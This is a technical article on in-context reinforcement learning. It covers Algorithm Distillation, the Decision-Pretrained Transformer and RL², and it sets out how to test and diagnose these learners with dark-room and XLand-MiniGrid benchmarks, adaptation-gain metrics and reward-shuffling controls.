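# Where in-context reinforcement learners fail: testing and diagnosing their limits

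## What an in-context reinforcement learner is and what it promises

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Ordinarily, an optimiser changes the agent's weights, the adjustable numbers of a neural network, so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. An in-context reinforcement learner is a sequence model, usually a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models), whose weights stay frozen after training. On an unfamiliar task, it takes as input the record of its own actions and rewards on that task, and its behaviour should improve as the record grows.

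Researchers abbreviate in-context reinforcement learning as ICRL. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to work from 2016 and credit the name to Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. The approach is attractive because updating a large network takes a lot of memory and computation, whereas adapting through the input requires only the forward passes the model already runs to choose its actions.

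### Tasks, policies and a dark room

Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, a reward function, a distribution of starting states and, in the version used here, a limit of $H$ steps. One step of interaction (an observation, an action and a reward) is a transition. One attempt at the task, from its start to its end or time limit, is an episode. The total reward of an episode is its return,

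$$G=\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t ,$$

though many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

Laskin and colleagues tested their models in an environment called Dark Room, a grid of 9 by 9 cells. The agent starts each episode in the centre and has 20 steps. At each step it can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. One cell is the goal and gives a reward of 1; every other cell gives 0. The agent observes only its own coordinates, so it cannot see which cell is the goal. Each of the 81 possible goal positions is a separate task, and the tasks look identical until the agent receives a reward.

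Suppose the goal lies three cells to the right of the start and two up. A walk of 20 steps can enter at most 20 of the 80 cells around the start, so a full search takes at least four episodes, and a learner may reasonably score zero in the first few. Once it has stepped on the goal, it should walk the five steps there in every later episode and then stand still. If each step that ends on the goal earns a reward of 1, this gives a return of 16 per episode.

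An ordinary policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ with frozen weights cannot behave like this. In the centre cell, its input is the same in episode 50 as in episode 1, so its action probabilities are the same too.

### A policy that takes its record as input

The remedy is to add an input:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t, C_t),\qquad \theta \text{ fixed.}$$

Here $o_t$ is the current observation, $\theta$ is the weights and $C_t$ is the context, the record of past transitions. The context has to include earlier episodes because in the dark room the agent needs to know where the reward came in an earlier attempt. The model's context window is the most context it can read at once.

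Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, set the two kinds of adaptation side by side:

$$\underbrace{\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta;\tau),\quad \pi_{\theta'}(a\mid o)}_{\text{learning in the weights}}\qquad\text{versus}\qquad \underbrace{\pi_\theta(a\mid o, C)}_{\text{learning in the context}}$$

On the left, experience $\tau$ changes the weights by a gradient step of size $\alpha$, and we can then discard the experience. On the right, $\tau$ stays in the input and influences the agent's actions from there.

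Their definition of ICRL is behavioural. A model with fixed weights must use its interaction history to infer how the task works and choose better actions as a result. A transformer that ignores its context fails this definition even if it was trained on trajectories and scores well on held-out tasks. The definition does not depend on architecture, so a recurrent network can meet it even though it carries forward a hidden state instead of an explicit record.

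A test can use a cold start, where the context is empty and the model has to gather all its own evidence, or a prompted start, where the context already contains demonstrations of the task. The cold start is harder and is a better test of whether a model has the promised ability, since a model given a good demonstration can do well just by copying it.

### Three ways to train such a model

Algorithm Distillation (AD), the method of Laskin and colleagues, rests on the thought that a reinforcement learning algorithm in the middle of training is itself a function from past experience to a next action. One can therefore imitate the algorithm and not merely the policy it ends up with. For the dark room the procedure goes as follows. Pick a goal, train an ordinary agent on it from scratch, and save every transition from the first blundering episode to the last competent one. That record is a learning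 history, and the algorithm that produced it is the source algorithm. Repeat for many goals. Then cut stretches out of the histories, each spanning several episodes, and train a transformer to predict the next action:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AD}}(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\!\left(a^{(n)}_t \mid h^{(n)}_{t-1},\, o^{(n)}_t\right)$$

The index $n$ runs over the histories, and $h_{t-1}$ is everything up to the previous step. The loss is large wherever the model gave low probability to the action the source algorithm took. Reward is only part of the input, and the model is not trained to maximise it directly. The model should still learn to improve, because the action it predicts comes from a slightly better policy than the ones earlier in the context, so predicting it accurately requires reproducing the improvement. AD therefore assumes that the histories show learning and that the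 context is long enough to capture it.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) has a different target. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, built each training example from a set of transitions $D$ from one task, a query state, and the optimal action $a^\ast$ for that state:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{j=1}^{|D|} -\log M_\theta\!\left(a^\ast \mid s_{\text{query}}, D_j\right)$$

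$D_j$ holds the first $j$ transitions of $D$, so the model is trained to predict the optimal action from little data as well as from much. The behaviour policy, which chose the actions recorded in $D$, can be anything, including random movement. However, the method requires someone to know the optimal action for every training task. This is trivial in the dark room, where the designer placed the goal, but much harder elsewhere. Lee and colleagues also tried using labels from agents trained with the standard algorithm PPO, with little loss in performance.

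*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) gives the clearest account of why a model trained to predict right answers ends up searching. It treats AD and DPT as two cases of imitating an expert. In AD the expert sees the same history as the model, but in DPT it also knows the task. The best the model can do in DPT is to output the average of the expert's choices over all tasks that fit the record so far. Before any reward, the goal could be in any direction, so that average spreads over several moves, and sampling from it makes the agent explore the room. Each empty cell in the record rules out one goal. After a reward only one goal is left, and the agent walks straight to it.

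For a slightly modified form of DPT, Lee and colleagues proved that this amounts to posterior sampling, which means drawing a task at random in proportion to its probability given the evidence, then acting optimally for it. The proof assumes a model that fits its training distribution exactly. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested models trained under realistic conditions on bandits (tasks with a single state, in which each action's reward comes from its own unknown distribution). A posterior sampler for such tasks must give the same action probabilities when its record is shuffled, and those probabilities must not drift on average when the model extends the record with its own predictions. DPT consistently violated the shuffling condition. Plain DPT predicts no rewards, so it could not be tested for drift. Two variants that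 do predict rewards failed both tests, even where their scores closely tracked those of Thompson sampling, the classical posterior sampler for bandits, so good returns on a task are weak evidence of how a model computes its actions.

The third route, memory-based meta-reinforcement learning, is the oldest, and it needs neither learning histories nor correct answers. In 2016 Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a recurrent network with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm but changed what counted as success. The network met a task drawn at random, stayed on it for $n$ episodes and kept its hidden state between them; the state was wiped only when a new task came. Leaving out the discount factor, the objective is

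$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{M\sim\rho}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_{k,t}\right],$$

with $M$ a task, $\rho$ the distribution of tasks and $r_{k,t}$ the reward at step $t$ of episode $k$. The sum over episodes is what teaches the agent to explore. An agent that spends the first episode combing the dark room gives up little there and collects the reward in all the episodes that follow. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes the two speeds involved: the weights change once every block of episodes on a task, while fast adaptation within the block takes place in the hidden state.

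This route requires a simulator for many training tasks and an outer algorithm that can optimise over such a long stretch. Duan and colleagues ran into the limits of the outer algorithm. On bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, their network collected 438.9 on average, against 463.7 for the Gittins index, a near-optimal classical method. The same network caught up when they trained it to imitate the Gittins index, so it had enough capacity, but reinforcement learning had not found the solution. Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023) later addressed this problem in *AMAGO* by training a long-context transformer on stored experience and over longer planning horizons. They call context length the most important bottleneck for such agents because it limits both memory and adaptation.

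### What the original papers reported

Duan and colleagues tested their agent on a task similar to the dark room, in which it had to find a target in a small, randomly generated maze using camera images. In mazes it had not trained on, the agent averaged 52.4 steps in successful first episodes and 39.1 in successful second episodes. In 91.7% of the mazes, the second path was no longer than the first. The average then rose to 43.9 steps by the fifth episode, but training had covered only two episodes. Sometimes the agent lost track of the target and went back to searching. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and results varied greatly between runs.

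Laskin and colleagues trained AD on 2,000 learning histories in each of their Dark environments, froze its weights, and ran it on test tasks for 1,000 episodes, starting with an empty context. Returns rose in every environment, including a larger room that gives a reward only once per episode and a three-dimensional water maze that the model observes as pixels. AD needed fewer episodes than its source algorithm, although the source algorithm ended slightly higher. The most informative comparison is with a model of the same design trained only on expert trajectories, whose returns stayed flat or fell in most environments. Laskin and colleagues' explanation is that expert data contain no exploration, so a model that has to explore faces situations unlike its training data. AD needed a context of two to four episodes to learn near-optimally.

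Lee and colleagues tested DPT in a 10 by 10 dark room on 20 goals absent from training. Given a set of random transitions with an average return of 1.1, DPT reached a return of 61.5. From a cold start, it solved the tasks faster than AD on average and ended with a higher return than RL². Grigsby and colleagues replicated AD on a task with a hidden key and a hidden door, and reported that AMAGO adapted within the first 500 steps while AD took several thousand more to converge.

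Nearly all of these "new" tasks were new goals in a familiar kind of room. The model could therefore have succeeded through task recognition, by identifying a task it had met in training or a close neighbour, or through task learning, by working out a new task from the evidence. Moeini and colleagues report that a leading hypothesis for why the early recurrent agents did so poorly on unfamiliar kinds of task is that they relied on recognition. The original AD work contains one test that separates the two explanations better, using ten-armed bandits. The reward was under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and under even-numbered arms in testing. AD still came close to UCB, the hand-written algorithm it had imitated, while RL² did not carry over as well. The result is striking, but a ten-armed bandit is a simple task.

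### The claim, and how it can fail

Stripped of its particular environments, the claim is this. Freeze the weights, put the model on a task it did not train on, and its return rises from episode to episode because of what its own record contains. Plotted against the number of episodes, the return traces an adaptation curve, and the claim predicts that the curve climbs. The words after "because" carry most of the weight, and they are the part a climbing curve cannot establish alone. There are several ways for the claim to be false, and in the dark room each looks different:

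- The test may be one that a model without any learning can pass, for instance because the goals cluster where a single sweeping walk would cross most of them.
- The model may act the same way whatever its context holds, a failure known as fixed-policy collapse, which can follow from training data that show no learning.
- It may handle the goal positions it trained on and fail on an out-of-distribution task, one of a kind that training did not cover, such as a room where the moves have different effects.
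- Rewards may be so rare that the search never reaches the goal, and then the record holds nothing to learn from.
- A run of bad episodes may fill the context and lead the model to continue in the same vein.
- The deployment may outlast the context window, so that the one episode in which the agent found the goal drops out of its input.
- The goal may move halfway through, leaving a context full of accurate reports about the wrong cell.
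- More tasks, data, parameters or context may raise the scores on familiar rooms without repairing any of this.

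## Choosing a test that a fixed policy cannot pass

On some tasks, a policy that ignores its record earns a good return, so a score means little until we know what such a policy could have scored on the same tasks. We can work this out for the dark room. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be in any of the 80 cells around the start, and every step that ends on it earns a reward of 1. A fixed policy cannot use rewards, so it walks the same way wherever the goal is. Each of its 20 steps ends on one cell, which is the goal in at most one of the 80 tasks. Its return per episode therefore sums to at most 20 over all the tasks, an average of 0.25. An agent that knows where the goal is earns $21-d$ when the goal is $d$ steps away, an average of 16.5 over the same goals. An agent must use the rewards to average more than 0.25, provided the goals do not cluster where one walk would cross most of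 them.

### Tasks, episodes and baselines

A test task is suitable when the agent cannot work out the solution from its first observation. The dark room qualifies because its goal is hidden. If the goal were visible, a fixed policy of walking to it would score perfectly from the first episode.

The hidden part of the task also has to stay the same from one episode to the next. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) found in *Vintix II* that earlier tests on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, let the goal position change between episodes, so a record of where the goal had been did not help in finding it again. Polubarov and colleagues kept the goal fixed across resets, both when collecting training data and when testing.

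The test must also leave room for improvement. On four of their ten families of training tasks, Polubarov and colleagues' model nearly matched the demonstrator's score in its first episode, so it had little room to improve after that. This is a good reason to use held-out tasks, in addition to the usual worry about memorisation.

The tester should fix the number of episodes in advance to avoid the temptation to stop at a lucky peak. Published tests vary a lot in length. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, ran their grid-world agents for 100 episodes, though they note that an optimal learner would need no more than four. A long test gives slow learners time to improve, but it can hide how quickly a fast one learns, as the arithmetic below shows.

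The basic result to report is the adaptation curve, averaged over the test tasks, with reference lines for a random agent and an expert. The random line shows which tasks need no skill. In the cooking benchmark from *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026), some partners can prepare the dishes alone, and a random agent paired with them scored almost as well as a trained one. The expert line shows how much of the possible improvement the model has achieved.

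Since rewards come on different scales in different tasks, testers usually normalise returns before averaging them:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{R_{\text{agent}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

A normalised score gives a random agent 0 and the expert 1. If random play earns 2 and the expert earns 12, an agent that earns 7 gets 0.5. Scores below 0 and above 1 are possible. When the expert barely beats random play, the denominator is tiny, so a little noise in the agent's return changes its score a lot. The score also depends on which expert is used. Polubarov and colleagues used stronger Meta-World demonstrators than the developers of an earlier agent did, and note that this lowers their own normalised scores in the comparison. Normalised scores from two papers are comparable only if their reference agents are too.

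### Adaptation gain

An average over the whole test doesn't show whether an agent learned. Suppose two agents each play 100 episodes of a task. Agent A scores 0.6 every time, while Agent B's score rises linearly from 0.2 to 1.0. Both average 0.6. They would also tie on the measure used by Tarasov and colleagues, which divides the area under the agent's adaptation curve by the area under the expert's.

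Jing and colleagues report a number that separates them. The adaptation gain is the mean return of the last $k$ episodes minus the mean return of the first $k$, where $N$ is the length of the test:

$$\Delta_k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=N-k+1}^{N}R_i\;-\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_i$$

With $k = 20$, agent A's gain is 0. Agent B's return in episode $i$ is $0.2+0.8\,(i-1)/99$. This averages 0.277 over episodes 1 to 20 and 0.923 over episodes 81 to 100, so its gain is about 0.65. The gain is less than the full increase of 0.8 because each window averages over 20 episodes in which the return is rising.

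On a task that does not change, a fixed policy has an expected gain of zero, since its returns come from the same distribution in every episode. Its measured gain can still differ from zero by chance. If a fixed policy succeeds 60% of the time on a pass-or-fail task, its return has a standard deviation of about 0.49 per episode, so the difference between two 20-episode averages has a standard deviation of about 0.15. A gain of 0.15 on a single task is therefore unremarkable. Averaged over 1,000 such tasks, the gain has a standard deviation of about 0.005, so an average gain of 0.15 would be overwhelming evidence against a fixed policy.

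The gain can also understate learning. Agent C fails its first four episodes and succeeds in the other 96. It learns faster than agent B and collects far more reward, but its gain is only 0.2 because its first 20 episodes average 0.8. With windows of four episodes, its gain would be 1. The window should therefore be no longer than a good learner needs to solve the task, and the learning curve should appear alongside the gain.

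Some papers plot the running maximum, the best score so far, which is misleading because it never falls and can rise without any learning. If a fixed policy's scores are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, its running maximum averages 0.5 after one attempt and 0.91 after ten.

### Control runs

A clearly positive gain rules out a policy that does the same thing in every episode, but it does not show that the model learned from its rewards. In learning histories, longer records go together with better play, so a model trained on them could play badly when its context is short and well when it is long, without using the rewards. Control runs separate these explanations by changing one part of the input and keeping the rest fixed.

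The simplest control is to clear the context between episodes. The model then starts each episode with no history, so its learning curve should stay flat at the level of the first episode. If the scores stay high, the competence was in the weights, or the observation revealed the task. A drop shows that earlier episodes contributed something, but not what, because clearing the context removes both the rewards and any information about how long the agent has been playing.

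To find out whether the rewards matter, the tester keeps the record and changes only the rewards in it. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) describes a careful version for language models that make repeated attempts at the same problem with their earlier attempts in context. There were four conditions: true rewards, rewards drawn at random from the observed ones, no rewards at all, and flipped rewards, in which the best value becomes the worst,

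$$r' = r_{\max}-r+r_{\min}.$$

The models beat a baseline with no context, but they did about as well with flipped or random rewards as with true ones. A model that learns from reward should do worse with flipped rewards than with none, since flipped rewards lead it towards its worst attempts. These models evidently gained from rereading their attempts, regardless of their scores. Another run used the same stored attempts in every condition. This matters because in a live run a changed reward changes the next action, so the records soon differ in more than their rewards.

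*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) found the opposite in other experiments on language models. The models assigned labels to inputs and received a reward for each guess, and when the rewards were removed or inverted, they did barely better than a model with an empty context. The difference in task may explain the disagreement. An earlier attempt at a maths problem contains useful working even if nobody marks it, but a list of guessed labels is of little use without knowing which guesses were right. The control therefore has to be run on the tasks of interest, since a result from one kind of task may not hold for another.

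*PARL* (2025), which prompts a language model with its own history, shows why a single control is not enough. In blackjack, the agent averaged 0.2 with its full history, −0.12 with random rewards in the history and −0.09 with no history, as expected if it was learning from its history. On another task, which it never solved, it scored −696.6 with its full history, −807.5 with random rewards and −568.95 with no history. The random-reward control alone would have suggested that the agent was learning, but it did better with no history at all.

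*Reward Is Enough* (2025) argues that language models learn from reward in context. Its evidence depends mostly on its controls, because the plots comparing them show running maxima, which can rise even when a fixed policy is sampled repeatedly. One control gave the model no rewards and asked only for a response different from those already in its context. Its running maximum ended significantly lower than that of the full method, so the extra improvement cannot come from repeated sampling alone.

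Removing rewards may also have no effect because the model did not need them during training. *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning* (2023) reports that dropping the rewards made a negligible difference on five game tasks for a model trained only on expert play.

Episode boundaries can also reveal where the goal is, even when the rewards are blanked out. In Tarasov and colleagues' version of the dark room, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, so the tester has to hide the boundaries as well as the rewards. The tester can then check the result against the bound. In a room where episodes always last 20 steps, a model that scores well above 0.25 without rewards has some other source of information.

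Another control replaces the model's record with one from a different task. In the dark room, for example, the agent could be given a task whose goal is at the top right and a context filled with episodes in which the reward came at the bottom left. An agent that reads its record should walk to the bottom left and find nothing. If its score does not change, the content of the record was not guiding it, and any earlier gain probably came from the record's length. This is the most direct check on whether long contexts merely trigger competent play, because the swapped record is as long and looks as skilled as the real one.

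The score of an expert that knows the task shows whether the task can be solved within the episode's time limit. Comparing the model's score with the expert's shows whether the model falls short in working out the task or in carrying it out. In the labelling experiments, the expert was the same language model with as many correct labels in its context as would fit. If a model does poorly even with those labels, better exploration will not solve the problem.

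### XLand-100B

In the dark room, the agent has to discover only the goal's position, but in XLand-MiniGrid it has to discover a whole procedure. XLand-MiniGrid is a family of grid worlds that runs fast enough on graphics processors for very large experiments. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent sees a small patch of the grid in front of it, is never shown the goal or the rules, and gets one reward at the end of the episode if it has met the goal. A rule changes objects when some condition holds. Suppose the goal is to stand next to a purple ball, but the room contains none. One rule creates a purple ball when the agent puts a red square beside a yellow pyramid. There is no yellow pyramid either, so the agent must first use another rule to make one from two other objects. Each task is therefore a tree, with the goal at the root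 and the rules that lead to it as the other nodes. The objects move to new positions at every reset, so the agent cannot repeat a remembered route, but it can use its knowledge of the rules in the next episode.

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) used these worlds to generate training data for in-context learners. Their main dataset, *XLand-100B*, covers 28,876 tasks with zero to nine rules and contains 112.6 billion transitions in 2.5 billion episodes. It took 50,000 GPU hours to collect. A smaller dataset, XLand-Trivial-20B, covers 10,000 tasks that have goals but no rules.

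They needed a source algorithm that could solve the tasks, but PPO starting from scratch could not, and on the hardest tasks it never received a reward. They therefore first used PPO to train one recurrent agent on 65,000 tasks at once for 25 billion transitions, with the goal and rules as an extra input. They then trained this agent separately on each of about 30,000 sampled tasks for another billion transitions, blanking out the extra input so that it had to learn the task by trial and error. Each of these runs used 8,192 parallel copies of the environment, and they recorded the first 32, which gave 32 learning histories per task of about 122,000 transitions each. Finally, they ran each task's finished policy over its histories and stored the action it would have taken at every step as a training target for DPT.

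Nikulin and colleagues discarded every task with a final return below 0.3, along with runs corrupted by hardware failures, about 1,000 tasks in all. This suits AD, but it also removes the tasks PPO could not learn, which are likely to be among the hardest. They also raise the concern that many histories start at a high reward because the agent had already trained on thousands of related tasks. These histories may therefore contain little of the early trial and error that a cold-started model has to go through.

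As baselines, Nikulin and colleagues trained AD and DPT models of 25 million parameters and ran them on 1,024 unseen tasks for 500 episodes each, starting from an empty context. AD's mean return rose from about 0.28 to about 0.4 on the trivial dataset and reached a similar level in fewer episodes on the full dataset. They tried context lengths from 512 to 4,096 transitions on the trivial data and from 1,024 to 4,096 on the full data, and reported improvement on both. They considered 512 too short for the full data, where the median episode lasts about 58 steps, compared with 22 in the trivial data.

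AD passes the basic test, since its return rises on tasks it has never seen, but the rise is small. The PPO agents behind the trivial dataset finished at 0.915 on average, so AD closed about a fifth of the gap between its starting return and theirs, although the two averages come from different tasks. Nikulin and colleagues count in-context learning as present when the mean return rises over the episodes, and they use no other evidence of learning. Excluding the suspicion about long contexts would require a test with another task's record.

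On the full dataset, with a context of 1,024 transitions, AD improved on tasks with few rules but did progressively worse as the trees grew deeper. Nikulin and colleagues measured this on tasks from the training set, so unfamiliar tasks cannot explain the failure. They think a single pass over so much data was clearly too little training, so a longer run might do better.

DPT showed no in-context learning, even on the tasks without rules. Nikulin and colleagues investigated this in a smaller environment, where the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, earning a reward of 1 for each. When the observation included a marker for whether the agent already had the key, DPT reached the best possible return. Without the marker, its return levelled off at 1 because it found the key but never the door. At test time, DPT's context holds only finished episodes and its query holds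 only the current observation, so nothing in its input indicates whether it has already picked up the key. XLand-MiniGrid poses the same difficulty, because the agent sees only part of the room and has to remember which rules it has triggered. These results show only that the original design needs observations that contain everything relevant to the next action, not that DPT fails in general.

These baselines date from 2024, with a revision in 2025, and are no longer the best results on the data. Tarasov and colleagues, three of whom also worked on XLand-100B, used 1% of the trivial dataset, keeping only the first third of one history per task. They compared AD with three models that had the same transformer but learned to estimate the future reward of each action instead of copying the recorded one. Over 150 episodes, AD ended with a mean return of 0.21, and the three value-based models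 ended at 0.39, 0.43 and 0.45. The best of them matched what AD had reached with about 100 times more data and more than three times as many test episodes, but it was still far below the PPO agents.

The same table shows why the gain should have its own column. For each of the four methods, the normalised area under the curve almost equals the return in the last episode (0.22 and 0.21 for AD, 0.46 and 0.45 for the best alternative). Each curve therefore either rose very little or rose within the first few episodes and then stopped. The two published numbers are consistent with the value-based models being better fixed policies, as in the first case, or faster learners, as in the second.

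### Which test can reveal which failure

Meta-World's ML10 and ML45 versions keep whole tasks for testing. ML10 has ten training tasks and five test tasks, according to *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025), and ML45 has 45 training tasks. AnyMDP, the task generator behind an agent called OmniRL, produces huge numbers of small decision problems with random transitions and rewards, according to *ICR-RL* (2025). In ICRL4AHT, Jing and colleagues' cooking benchmark, the unknown is a partner whose policy stays fixed throughout the test. One track puts new partners in familiar kitchens, and the other changes the kitchen as well.

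| Test | What the agent must find out | Failure it can reveal | Failure it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-room grids | Where the goal is | Acting the same way whatever the record holds | Failure on a new kind of task |
| XLand-MiniGrid | The goal and the chain of rules leading to it | Inability to work out a procedure from one reward per episode | Failure outside a single family of grid worlds |
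| Meta-World ML10 and ML45 | Which movement earns reward, and where the target is | Failure on a manipulation task absent from training | Whether exploration or arm control is at fault, unless an expert run accompanies it |
| AnyMDP | Which actions lead where, and which pay | Reliance on recognising familiar tasks | Trouble with images or continuous movement |
| ICRL4AHT | How an unknown partner behaves | Inability to adjust to another agent's habits | Failure when the partner changes midway |

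## Checking whether the model learns or repeats a fixed policy

A well-chosen test run from a cold start can't distinguish between three causes of a flat adaptation curve. The model may ignore its context and act the same way whatever it contains, which is fixed-policy collapse. It may use its context but only continue the policy it finds there, so a poor first episode leads to a poor second one. Or it may be learning too slowly for the improvement to show before the test ends.

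Filling the context in advance helps to distinguish learning from repeating a fixed policy. Laskin and colleagues prompted AD with stretches of learning histories from held-out dark-room tasks, ranging from almost random to almost expert play. AD improved on every starting policy until it was near-optimal, and it did so sooner when the starting policy was better. They gave the same prompts to a model trained by expert distillation, which applies AD's architecture and loss to expert trajectories instead of learning histories. That model improved slightly and then stayed at the level of the policy in its context. Its score depended on the context, so it had not collapsed in the strict sense, but it used the context only as a policy to copy.

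| Context before the first move | Model that ignores its context | Model that copies the recent policy | Model that learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Its usual score, throughout | Stays near its first-episode score | Climbs |
| Weak episodes from the same task | Its usual score, throughout | Stays weak | Climbs |
| Expert episodes from the same task | Its usual score, throughout | Expert score | Expert score |

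A tester who prompts the model only with expert play will mistake copying for learning. Prompts that show weak play can reveal the difference, but they should include at least one reward, because otherwise even a good learner has little information to learn from.

### How training produces a model that does not improve

AD and DPT both learn by predicting actions, so a model comes to use its context only as far as this improves its predictions. Write $L(o)$ for the lowest average loss a predictor can reach when it sees only the current observation, and $L(o,h)$ for the lowest it can reach when it also sees the history. The most that the history can contribute is

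$$V_{\text{context}}=L(o)-L(o,h).$$

A dark-room expert might always walk sideways first and then up or down. Of the 80 possible goals, 36 lie in columns to the right of the centre, 36 in columns to the left, and 4 each directly above and below. In the centre cell, the best prediction without a history gives left and right a probability of 0.45 each and up and down 0.05 each, for an average loss of 1.02. A predictor whose history includes an earlier visit to the goal can predict the move with certainty, so the context lowers the loss in this cell from 1.02 to 0.

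Now suppose the goal cell has a different colour, so that the observation reveals the task. The predictor without a history also has a loss of 0, so the context does not improve the predictions. Weights that ignore the history reach the lowest possible loss, and training does not favour weights that use it. If a later task hides the goal, the model will never have needed to infer it from the history. A starting position that correlates with the goal can also reveal the task, as can a reward so dense that the first step shows the direction. Laskin and colleagues left out the Atari games and OpenAI Gym tasks of earlier work partly because an agent can often infer the task from the observation or the dense reward alone.

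Learning histories reduce this problem but don't remove it. Even when the goal is visible, earlier episodes show how skilled the source algorithm was at that point, so an AD model can get some benefit from them. But it can learn from them only how well to play, not where the goal is. A simple check before any large training run is to train two small models on the same data, one with earlier episodes in its context and one without. If their losses on held-out data are equal, the model cannot learn to use earlier episodes from that data.

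Expert-only data cause a different problem, in which the context is useful but the model learns the wrong way to use it. In every training record the expert reaches the goal in every episode, so the rule "walk where you walked last time" predicts nearly every action after the first episode. On a cold start the model has no earlier walk to copy, so it guesses a direction, say left, and finds nothing. In the second episode its context contains a failed walk, which never happened in training. The model has therefore seen no example of an agent changing its route after a failure, so it follows the rule and goes left again.

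Slow learning histories are the least obvious cause, since they do contain improvement. Suppose the source algorithm's success rate rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 2,110 episodes and the context window shows 70 of them. Inside the window, the policy improves by $70/2110$, or about 3 percentage points. To see how little this matters to the loss, reduce each episode to one decisive action, right or wrong, and take the moment when the source algorithm gets it right half the time. The best possible predictor says 0.5 and has a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$. A predictor that simply averages the 70 episodes it sees is about 35 episodes out of date, so it says 0.483. Its extra loss is

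$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.483}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.517}\approx 0.0006,$$

which is less than a thousandth of the total. The training signal for noticing the improvement is that small. The trend is also hard to see. The later 35 episodes in the window contain on average 1.7 percentage points more successes than the earlier 35, while chance alone gives that difference a standard deviation of 12 points.

Keeping only every tenth episode makes the window span 700 of the original episodes, and the policy improves by about 33 points inside it. The averaging predictor is then 17 points out of date, and its extra loss is about 0.06, roughly a hundred times more than before.

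A model can also fail this test because its training histories improve slowly. A model that imitated the original histories perfectly would improve by $1/2110$ per episode. In a 100-episode test that compares the first and last 20 episodes, its adaptation gain would be $80/2110$, or 0.04, which most testers would call a failure. The same model trained on every tenth episode would gain 0.38. The tester should therefore plot the source algorithm's learning curve, thinned in the same way as the training data, alongside the model's. If the model keeps pace with that curve, it has done what AD trained it to do, and the tester needs faster histories or a longer test.

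### The experiments that isolated the causes

Experiments from 2022 and 2024 first separated these causes, and later results have qualified their findings. Laskin and colleagues' comparison of AD with expert distillation is the cleanest. Both models saw contexts that spanned several episodes and only the data differed, so a long context alone cannot explain AD's improvement. Expert distillation otherwise stayed flat or got worse, but it improved slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, the task with the hidden key and door. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the agent starts each episode in a random cell and sometimes lands beside the key.

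"In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation" tests the role of the context window by training AD with several context lengths. (The text places this experiment in the dark room, but the plot's caption places it in Dark Key-to-Door.) Improvement first appeared with a window of about one episode, and near-optimal learning needed two to four. The one-episode threshold makes sense because a window of that length still holds most of the previous attempt when the agent begins a new one. The paper also uses context length to explain why the Decision Transformer, an earlier sequence model for reinforcement learning, did not learn in context on Atari. Its training data came from an agent that was learning, but its context held only 10 to 17 transitions of games that can last thousands.

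Laskin and colleagues also thinned the training data for an AD model. They trained a source algorithm on 2,048 key-and-door tasks for 2,000 episodes each and kept every tenth episode, which left 200 per task. The AD model learned new tasks much faster than the source algorithm had.

Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, asked whether the histories have to come from learning. Their method, AD^ε, adds noise to a policy that can already do the task. At each step the agent takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise follows the policy. The value of $\varepsilon$ starts at 1 and falls a little after every action, reaching 0 for the last 10% of the data. The resulting record looks like a learning history because performance improves from start to end, although no learning took place. In the dark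 room and Dark Key-to-Door, a transformer trained on these records did about as well as AD trained on real learning histories. The same model trained only on expert trajectories did far worse and showed no benefit from its context.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to improve in context without imitating a learning algorithm. The steady rise in performance may not be the cause, though, because noise also adds failed attempts, detours and unrewarded cells, which expert data lack. A run with constant noise would separate the two explanations, but the paper does not report one.

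Zisman and colleagues varied how quickly the demonstrator improved. In Dark Key-to-Door, with a demonstrator at half the optimal score, they spread the fall in $\varepsilon$ over 200, 2,000, 4,000 or 10,000 episodes per goal while keeping the number of goals and the amount of data the same. The model beat its demonstrator at 200 episodes and by the largest margin at 2,000, but its performance declined on the slower schedules. They think the fastest schedule contains too little exploration and the slow ones make the improvement hard to detect.

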